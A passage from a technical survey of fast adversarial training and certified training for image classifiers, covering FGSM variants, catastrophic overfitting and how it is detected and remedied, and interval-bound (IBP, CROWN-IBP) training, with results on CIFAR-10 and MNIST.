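Clipping moves any value outside the range [x_j − ε, x_j + ε] to the nearer endpoint. PGD training with k steps needs k + 1 gradient passes per batch. Ten steps therefore need 11 passes, 5.5 times as many as the two needed for FGSM training. "Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, avoids the separate attack pass by using the same gradient pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats this several times on each batch.

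Researchers test with more steps and several random starts. PGD-50-10 means 50 steps from each of 10 starts, and an image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every start. AutoAttack is a stronger standard test that combines four attacks and has no settings to tune.

### Adding noise before the gradient step

Two variants of FGSM take the gradient at a randomly shifted input. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, introduced RS-FGSM, in which RS stands for "random start":

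η = uniform noise between −ε and ε for each value

x_RS = x + clip( η + 1.25ε · sign(gradient at x + η), −ε, ε )

N-FGSM, from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping:

η = uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε for each value

x_N = x + η + ε · sign(gradient at x + η)

| Method | Starting point | Step size | Clipped to the box | Largest possible change to a value | Gradient passes per batch |
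|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | original image | ε | not needed | ε | 2 |
| RS-FGSM | random, within ε | 1.25ε | yes | ε | 2 |
| N-FGSM | random, within 2ε | ε | no | 3ε | 2 |
| PGD with k steps | random, within ε | often ε/4 | after every step | ε | k + 1 |

N-FGSM can produce images outside the box, so their loss may exceed the worst-case loss within it. This makes N-FGSM unsuitable for measuring robustness at radius ε, but the images can still be useful for training.

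de Jorge and colleagues dropped the clipping because it removes part of the gradient step. When the noise is strong, a clipped perturbation ends up looking much like the noise alone. They prefer to think of the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the image that happens before the attack begins. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already tried RS-FGSM without clipping. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%.

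Adding a random start greatly improved FGSM training in experiments by Wong and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain FGSM training reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. A random start with step ε raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised it to 46.06%. Training took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes with the same speedup techniques. Lengthening the RS-FGSM step to 2ε reduced robust accuracy to 0.00% again.

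### How a network can fit the attack without becoming robust

The zeros in these results are examples of catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, while it keeps or even improves its robustness to the single-step attack used in training. A network with one input is enough to show how this can happen. Let the input change by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.2, and let the logit difference be

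z(δ) = 0.3 − 4δ + 8·ReLU(δ − 0.1)

At δ = 0 the slope of z is −4, so FGSM increases δ as far as it can, to 0.2. There z is 0.3, the same as at δ = 0, and the network appears robust. But the network's answer is wrong for every δ between 0.075 and 0.125. At δ = 0.1, halfway along the step, z is −0.1. A PGD attack that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.05 reaches this point on its second step.

FGSM training can create such a network because it measures the loss only at the end of the step. The table compares four possible networks, all with z = 0.3 at the original input.

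| z(δ) | z at δ = 0.1 | z at δ = 0.2 | Loss at the FGSM input | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 − 4δ | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 − 4δ + 8·ReLU(δ − 0.1) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 − 4δ + 16·ReLU(δ − 0.1) | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 − δ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both bent networks have a lower FGSM loss than the network in the last row, which is the only robust one. Increasing the weight on the ReLU from 8 to 16 lowers the FGSM loss further, but the network still gives the wrong answer at δ = 0.1. With a weight of 16, the loss at the attacked input is lower than the loss at the original input, which is 0.55. After the collapse, real networks can also be more accurate on FGSM inputs than on clean ones.

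In the network with weight 8, RS-FGSM's random start and step of 1.25ε put the training input in the gap, between 0.075 and 0.125, one time in eight. With a step of 2ε, every start ends at 0.2 or −0.2, so the network never trains on inputs in the gap. This matches the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at that step size, though the explanation may not hold for real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

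Trained networks show the same pattern as the example. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli plotted slices of the input space before and after a collapse and found a new decision boundary along the FGSM direction, so that small FGSM steps fooled the network more often than large ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes and found that its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has learned to withstand particular step sizes instead of every perturbation in the box.

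### What the collapse looks like in training runs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Until around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times that under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was nearly as effective an attack as PGD's many steps. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

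Noise can delay the collapse without preventing it. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 200-epoch runs in which FGSM training collapsed near epoch 30 and RS-FGSM training near epoch 180. A short run that finishes without collapsing is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would too.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 batches during FGSM training and found that most of the robustness disappeared within 75 batches. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and images that the network had classified by a small margin tended to fail first.

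### Competing explanations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measure it with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point in its box. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the direction FGSM computed at the original image was nearly useless elsewhere in the box.

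They also produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Some networks may therefore stay robust without being very linear, so a drop in alignment is only a warning sign.

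In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute the collapse to very small gradients. If a pixel's gradient changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, its perturbation jumps from +ε to −ε, although the loss barely depends on that pixel. They argue that many such jumps change the attack abruptly and cause huge weight updates. In their runs, the weights changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse. When they set the smallest 35% of each image's gradients to zero before taking the sign, the collapse did not occur. Accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 47.55%, compared with 50.04% for training with ten-step PGD.

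This supports their account but does not prove it. The jump in the weights may be an effect of the collapse, and ignoring a third of the gradients also weakens the attack, which could help for other reasons.

Researchers also disagree about why noise helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training inputs more varied, since FGSM produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD perturbations forced onto corners. The network's robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with normal PGD, so training on well-chosen corners is harmless. They proposed that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. On average, an RS-FGSM perturbation is as long as one that changes every pixel by about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.35% robust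 accuracy at a test radius of 8/255, almost the same as the 45.60% of RS-FGSM.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with that account, because its perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, yet it resists the collapse better than RS-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the noise has to grow with the step. With noise of radius ε, a step of 1.25ε gave a robust accuracy of 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. They suspect that strong noise smooths the loss surface.

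Pan asks why training does not restore robustness after it collapses. In the 100 batches around the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along that line the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Because the loss differs so little, gradient descent does little to move the weights back toward the robust ones.

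*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a related account, treating the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, much as a backdoored network responds to a hidden pattern in its input. These accounts are compatible, since a network that detects the FGSM pattern could have both a bent loss surface and a low training loss. None of them yet predicts when a given run will collapse.

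### Detecting the collapse

The FGSM training loss doesn't show whether a run has collapsed, so detecting collapse requires a multi-step attack on held-out images after every epoch. Ten-step PGD on 1,000 images adds about a tenth to the gradient passes of an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10. The clear sign of collapse is that FGSM accuracy jumps while PGD accuracy falls to near zero. Pan counts a run as collapsed if PGD accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

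A weak multi-step attack can hide the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

Some measurements give a little warning. Teymourian and colleagues use PertAlign, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step. In the one-input example it is −1 because the slope has reversed. PertAlign adds almost no computation, since training already computes the first gradient for the attack and the second only requires extending the weight update's backpropagation by one layer. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That leaves time for an automatic response, but a person reading a log once per epoch would miss the warning.

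Even PGD can miss a failure. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained networks with more than twenty methods under the same conditions, three times each. For ELLE, a method described below, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.19% under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.27 points. These figures would be consistent with two sound runs and a third that scored about 37% under PGD but about 3% under AutoAttack. PGD is good enough for monitoring training, but the finished network should be tested with a stronger attack.

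### Ordinary remedies and where they fail

Early stopping keeps the last weights saved before the collapse. It requires no change to the training method, but it leaves the network undertrained. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training in time, the network reached 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy, both well below what RS-FGSM reached in a full run. Early stopping also helps less as the radius grows. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a robust accuracy of 22.24% for RS-FGSM with early stopping and 30.65% for ten-step PGD.

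Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the loss. Because the penalty depends on a gradient, updating the weights requires differentiating through that gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this step by comparing losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value obtained by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two.

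The next table lists the training times and AutoAttack accuracies that Pan and Yao measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with failures reported in several papers. All their networks used averaged weights and the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Choosing the checkpoint this way is a form of early stopping, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero.

| Training method | Time relative to FGSM | AutoAttack accuracy | Known failures |
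|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 | 37.28% | collapses above 6/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| RS-FGSM | 1.0 | 43.09% | 0% at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 8/255 in long runs |
| N-FGSM | 1.0 | 47.77% | needs different settings at 12/255 on SVHN |
| ELLE | 1.5 | 32.46% | highly unstable at 8/255 |
| GradAlign | 2.8 | 47.99% | none up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but hard to tune on some networks |
| PGD with averaged weights | 3.5 | 50.49% | no collapse in this comparison |

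The radii in the last column come from 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and 15-epoch runs on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and they can change with the training setup. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli extended the range of RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 11/255 by dropping the clipping. On a wider network, N-FGSM's default noise was too weak at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and de Jorge and colleagues had to double it. On the same network, they found no settings that made GradAlign competitive on SVHN at 6/255 or above. PGD training with only two steps also collapses at large radii.

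The choice of method hardly matters at small radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they tried performed almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. At 8/255, N-FGSM is the obvious first choice among these remedies because it nearly matches GradAlign with about a third of the computation. For larger radii, De Palma and colleagues consider noise insufficient and recommend an explicit penalty on nonlinearity. Another option is to add interval bounds to the training loss, since they cover the points that a single step skips.

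### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Pan's 2026 method has the highest AutoAttack accuracy among single-step methods on the standard image benchmarks. It trains on clean images and adds two penalties that keep the logits of each FGSM input close to those of the original. It also keeps a running average of the weights. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and if this is more than eight points below its best value, it replaces the current weights with the averaged ones.

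| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method (2026) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. NuAT penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training. Training with Pan's method takes about half as long as PGD training but about 40% longer than the strongest earlier single-step methods.

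On CIFAR-10, half the runs without the reset collapsed. The timing of the reset also matters. One run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of eight points but at 7.94% with a threshold of ten, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. Resetting fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses along with the weights. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the full method collapsed, but four runs are too few to statistically rule out a failure rate of up to 53%.

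The margins over PGD are small. Pan also tuned the penalties separately for each dataset, while taking the other methods' results from the shared benchmark. These results support the claim that one gradient step can now match PGD at this radius, but not that it is better.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one that moves pixels with small gradients less than pixels with large ones. Combined with a random start and a penalty on changes in the output, this step reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times the compute of FGSM. With the ordinary FGSM step in the same recipe, one of three runs collapsed. This is further evidence that moving every pixel by the full step contributes to catastrophic overfitting.

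A method that works well on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested single-step methods at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical tissue images. N-FGSM had 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack.

SORA adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the noisy starting point and g′ the gradient at the attacked input. The method tracks a moving average v of

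(sign(g) · g′) / (sum of all |g_j|)

This ratio is 1 if the loss is linear along the step, and it falls when the gradient turns away or reverses. The maximum step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε, and each pixel gets a random step between zero and that maximum. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies when v is above about 0.68. The maximum step stayed at the cap for almost the entire run on CIFAR-10 but kept changing on PathMNIST. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

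SORA used the same settings on every dataset, so it is the better-supported choice for unfamiliar images when there is no time for tuning. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 15.52% for N-FGSM. Neither Pan nor Teymourian and colleagues compared their method with the other's, and their main comparisons all use a radius of 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that the advantage of ten-step PGD over single-step training grows with the radius, so PGD remains the safer choice for larger radii when there is enough computing power.

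## Training on interval bounds alone

Training on the IBP loss lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it also covers inputs that an attack misses. This training is hard to start because the bounds on an untrained network are too wide to be useful.

### The recipe

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of two losses:

loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss

The clean loss is the ordinary cross-entropy at the unperturbed image, and κ is its weight, between 0 and 1. Some papers put the coefficient on the IBP loss instead, so a value of κ from one paper can mean the opposite in another. Training has three phases:

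1. Warm-up: ε is 0 and κ is 1, so the network learns to classify unperturbed images.
2. Ramp-up: ε rises linearly from 0 to the training radius, while κ falls linearly from 1 to its final value, usually 0 or 0.5.
3. Final phase: training continues with both values fixed and a falling learning rate.

Once the ramp-up begins, each training step also propagates the box around every image and backpropagates through the bounds. This needs no special software, because the IBP rules consist of multiplications, additions, absolute values and ReLUs. Gowal and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which they divided by ten twice during training.

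| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 3,200 | 160 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,600 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 60,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Warm-up steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Ramp-up steps | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning-rate cuts after | 15,000 and 25,000 steps | 60,000 and 90,000 steps | 120,000 and 180,000 steps |

The training radius can be larger than the test radius. On CIFAR-10 it was 10% larger, and the MNIST network that did best at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

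The ramp-up is essential. When Gowal and colleagues left it out on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network got above 11.35% accuracy. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a one, so these networks probably classified every image as a one.

The final value of κ sets a tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained Gowal and colleagues' large network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different κ schedules. Lowering κ from 1 to 0 gave 41.57% clean and 29.19% certified accuracy. Stopping at 0.5 instead raised clean accuracy to 50.99% and lowered certified accuracy to 27.32%. Keeping κ at 0 from the start was slightly worse on both measures than lowering it from 1 to 0.

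### Results from 2018

Early papers report verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' results were surprising at the time because IBP gave looser bounds than the methods it beat.

| Benchmark | Best earlier verified error | IBP training, exact solver | IBP training, interval bounds only | Clean error after IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 1.06% |
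| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 50.51% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | none | not run | 93.87% | 84.04% |

At the larger radii, the exact solver certified hardly any images that the interval bounds had missed, because the networks had learned weights for which IBP is nearly exact. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the bounds stayed looser and an earlier method with tighter bounds did better than IBP.

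Zhang and colleagues, after asking Gowal and colleagues, reported that the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 required an additional PGD loss during training. Without it, the verified error was 72.91% with the exact solver and 73.52% with interval bounds, so training on interval bounds alone produced only about half of the improvement. On ImageNet64, always giving the same answer would result in an error of 99.9%, so 93.87% was a real but small improvement. The same network had a clean error of 48.84% after ordinary training.

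### Why the bounds explode at initialisation

Standard initialisation scales the weights of a neuron with n inputs in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps activations at a stable size because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths add up without cancelling, so they grow by a factor proportional to √n at every layer.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* makes this precise. Let Δ_i be the average width of the intervals in layer i before the ReLU, and n_i the number of inputs to each neuron in that layer. At initialisation, a ReLU halves the expected width, which gives

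Δ_i / Δ_(i−1) = (n_i / 2) · (average of |W_i|)

The paper calls this ratio the difference gain. For the common Xavier initialisation, it is √n_i / 4. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10, this gives gains of about 6, 6, 8.5, 8.5 and 45 for the five hidden layers after the first. Without batch normalisation, the intervals would therefore become about 117,000 times wider between the first hidden layer and the last.

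With bounds this wide, the IBP loss depends mostly on interval width and very little on the image. The optimiser can reduce it fastest by shrinking weights or switching neurons off. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is negative, its output interval is the single point 0, with zero width. Networks trained on the IBP loss therefore accumulate dead neurons, which contribute nothing to the classification and pass back no gradient.

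A long ramp-up avoids the worst of this, because the intervals are narrow while ε is small and the weights have time to adapt. However, it takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, a 2020 version of CROWN-IBP, a method described below, needed 2,000 epochs, including 900 of warm-up and ramp-up.

### Scaled initialisation, BatchNorm and two regularisers

Shi and colleagues shorten the schedule with three changes. The first is to draw the weights of each layer from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

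σ_i = √(2π) / n_i

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ_i·√(2/π), so the difference gain is exactly 1.

The second is to put batch normalisation after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last. This moves the interval centres towards zero before the ReLU, so fewer neurons are permanently off. Earlier networks left it out of some or all layers. The means and standard deviations come from the unperturbed images.

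The third change adds two penalties during the ramp-up. One keeps the intervals from widening. With m hidden layers, a tolerance t between 0 and 1, and Δ_0 for the width of the input intervals, it is

L_tight = 1/(t·m) · Σ over layers i of ReLU( t − Δ_0/Δ_i )

The penalty is zero for a layer whose intervals are at most 1/t times as wide as those at the input. The other penalty balances the neurons that are always on against those that are always off:

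L_relu = 1/(t·m) · Σ over layers i of [ ReLU( t − min(p_i, 1/p_i) ) + ReLU( t − min(q_i, 1/q_i) ) ]

To find p_i, add up the interval centres of all neurons in layer i that are always on, and divide by the same sum for those that are always off, with its sign reversed. The ratio q_i compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. Both ratios are 1 when the groups balance. The full training loss is

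IBP loss + λ·(L_tight + L_relu), with λ = λ_0·(1 − ε/ε_target)

The penalties fade out as ε approaches ε_target, and the final phase uses the IBP loss alone. The mixture has no clean loss, so κ is 0 throughout the ramp-up.

Shi and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 for 160 epochs. They certified the networks with IBP and averaged the figures over five runs.

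| BatchNorm | Scaled initialisation | Both penalties | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| convolutional layers only | no | no | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| all hidden layers | no | no | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| all hidden layers | yes | no | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| all hidden layers | no | yes | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| all hidden layers | yes | yes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

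Most of the improvement comes from normalising the one hidden fully connected layer, which has the largest difference gain. The scaled initialisation helps only when combined with the penalties. One reason may be that smaller weights do not change how tight the bounds are. Shi and colleagues also point out that the scaling reduces the variance of the outputs, which can harm early ramp-up, when training is still close to ordinary training.

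Their best run reached 34.97% certified accuracy after about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. The 2,000-epoch version of CROWN-IBP had reached 33.38% with roughly 20 times the computation.

### CROWN-IBP: a linear bound at the output

Zhang and colleagues had already dealt with the loose early bounds in 2019 by starting with tighter ones. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first uses IBP in a forward pass to find an interval for every hidden neuron. A backward pass then works from each logit difference towards the input, replacing every ReLU with a straight line. This gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the logit difference and whose minimum over the box is easy to find.

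The lines depend on the intervals from the forward pass. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear. If its input v can range from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU's output lies below the line

u·(v − l) / (u − l)

and above either 0 or v. The method uses v as the lower line if u is greater than |l|, and 0 otherwise. It needs the upper line where the ReLU counts against the correct class and the lower line where it counts in favour.

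The two-input network from the section on interval arithmetic shows the gain. At ε = 0.2, IBP gives x1 − x2 a range of −0.2 to 0.6, so a1 is at most 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15. The other unit is always on. Substituting both into z = 1.5·a2 − a1 − 0.5 gives

z ≥ 0.75·x1 + 2.25·x2 − 0.65

The right side is smallest at (0.4, 0.2), where it equals 0.1, so CROWN-IBP certifies the box. IBP alone gave a lower bound of −0.2 on the same box, and the true minimum is 0.2.

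The full CROWN method runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron, which is too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP runs one only for the outputs, so with ten classes the backward pass takes about ten times as long as an ordinary forward pass.

During the ramp-up, the training loss uses a mixture of the two lower bounds,

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

which is itself a valid lower bound. The coefficient β usually falls from 1 to 0, so the final phase is plain IBP training. By then the two bounds are almost equal, because the network has learned weights that suit IBP. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was the exception again: Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 there because linear bounds had worked better than IBP at small radii.

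CROWN-IBP reduced the verified error from 8.21% to 7.02% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 55.88% to 46.03% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255 it reached 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs. It was also less sensitive to the schedule. In tests on many smaller networks, IBP with κ = 0 did not converge reliably when the ramp-up was short.

The advantage did not carry over to networks with full batch normalisation. In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.33%, compared with 32.99% for plain IBP. They used a faster variant of CROWN-IBP that tends to need long schedules, so the comparison may understate its performance. Researchers retuned both methods in 2026, so the figures here are mainly of historical interest.

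### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Tighter bounds certify more images on any ordinary network, so one would expect them to be better for training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same networks with five kinds of bound and certifying each network with the bound used to train it. The bounds were IBP; CROWN; CROWN-IBP, with β kept at 1 throughout; DeepZ, which amounts to affine arithmetic; and hBox, which is exact for affine layers but uses intervals for any ReLU that can be on or off.

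| Bound used for training | Tightness score | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

The tightness score sums, over many radii, how many images each bound certifies on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. IBP has the lowest score but the best results on both datasets.

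Training with hBox gave a worse network than training with IBP, even though the hBox bound is at least as tight on every network. hBox certifies every network that IBP certifies, so the best network under hBox must be at least as good as the best under IBP. Gradient descent must therefore have failed to find such a network when training with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0. When w becomes positive, u exceeds |l| and the lower line switches from 0 to v, so the bound drops to just above 0 and then rises with w. An optimiser that starts at w = 0.2 and follows the gradient to raise the bound will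 therefore increase w, even though a small decrease to 0 would raise the bound to 1 immediately. A real network has thousands of ReLUs that can cause such jumps.

The example also shows that CROWN can be looser than IBP. For w = 0.2, CROWN gives a bound of 0.2 because its linear lower bound on the ReLU goes below zero, although the ReLU's output never does. This looseness probably contributes to an odd result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a four-layer MNIST network on the IBP loss at ε = 0.3 and found a verified error of 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN. IBP is therefore a sensible first choice for certifying an IBP-trained network, even when a more sophisticated verifier is available.

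The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient, the IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable ReLU, and both u and l depend on δ, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply with each layer. For a network with five affine layers of 100 units each, the formula in the paper gives a worst-case degree of 5.4 billion. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

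The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because the five bounds differ in many ways. Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of continuity by artificially widening the IBP intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the weights change. The jumping version is always tighter than the constant one. On MNIST, at a moderate amount of widening, the constant version certified 80.0%. The jumping version certified 81.8% when jumps were rare, 79.0% when they were 300 times as frequent, and 57.0% when they were 1,000 times as frequent. Extra tightness therefore helps when the loss has few discontinuities, but enough discontinuities outweigh the benefit.

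They also tried to repair the tighter bounds directly. Fixing CROWN's lower line removes the jump in the example but introduces another, and removing that one too makes the bound much looser. None of their modified bounds trained better networks than IBP.

Zhang and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. The IBP calculation is a ReLU network of the same depth, with the two corners x − ε and x + ε as its inputs and the lower bounds as its outputs. Training on the IBP loss is then ordinary training of this larger network, which optimisers do well. They suspect that with a linear bound, the optimiser shrinks the weights instead because that is easier. In one MNIST run with Wong and Kolter's bound, the norm of a convolutional layer grew until ε reached about 0.2 and then began to fall, whereas it kept rising in CROWN-IBP training.

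### Smoothing the loss

If the loss surface is the problem, then a smoother one should let tight bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + noise), with noise from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

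They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast, and that its local optima are less sharp. The smoothed loss is an average that nobody can compute exactly for a real network, so they estimate it from samples in two ways. PGPE uses only the values of the loss, while RGS also uses its gradients and is up to 40 times faster.

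| Bound used for training | Certified accuracy, ordinary gradient | Certified accuracy, PGPE | Certified accuracy, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN. Smoothing with RGS reverses the order, so the tightest bound performs best and IBP performs worst. Smoothing even harms IBP, whose loss was already continuous and so doesn't benefit from the added noise. This reversal is the strongest evidence for Jovanović and colleagues' explanation, because smoothing changes the loss surface but not the bounds.

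The best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training, and DeepPoly's computation grows with the square of the network's depth. The noise level must also be tuned. On a small convolutional network, Balauca and colleagues found that σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum and σ = 0.00005 removed it, but σ = 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely. IBP therefore remains the practical choice for networks the size of CNN7, even though its looseness is not itself an advantage.

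### What IBP training does to the weights

IBP training works because the weights change until the bounds are no longer loose. Mao and colleagues track this change with propagation tightness, the ratio from the section on interval arithmetic that is 1 for exact bounds. For a ReLU network they compute it at a given image as

tightness = |D_L W_L ··· D_1 W_1| **1** / ( D_L |W_L| ··· D_1 |W_1| **1** )

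separately for each output. Here **1** is a vector of ones, and D_k is a diagonal matrix that keeps the ReLUs that are on at the image and removes those that are off. The formula is exact for very small boxes. On a small MNIST network, it was within 0.5% of the true ratio up to ε = 0.05 and within 2.2% at 0.1.

The two-input network shows how training raises the tightness. Let the weight of a1 in the logit difference be an adjustable number c, so that

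z = 1.5·a2 − c·a1 − 0.5

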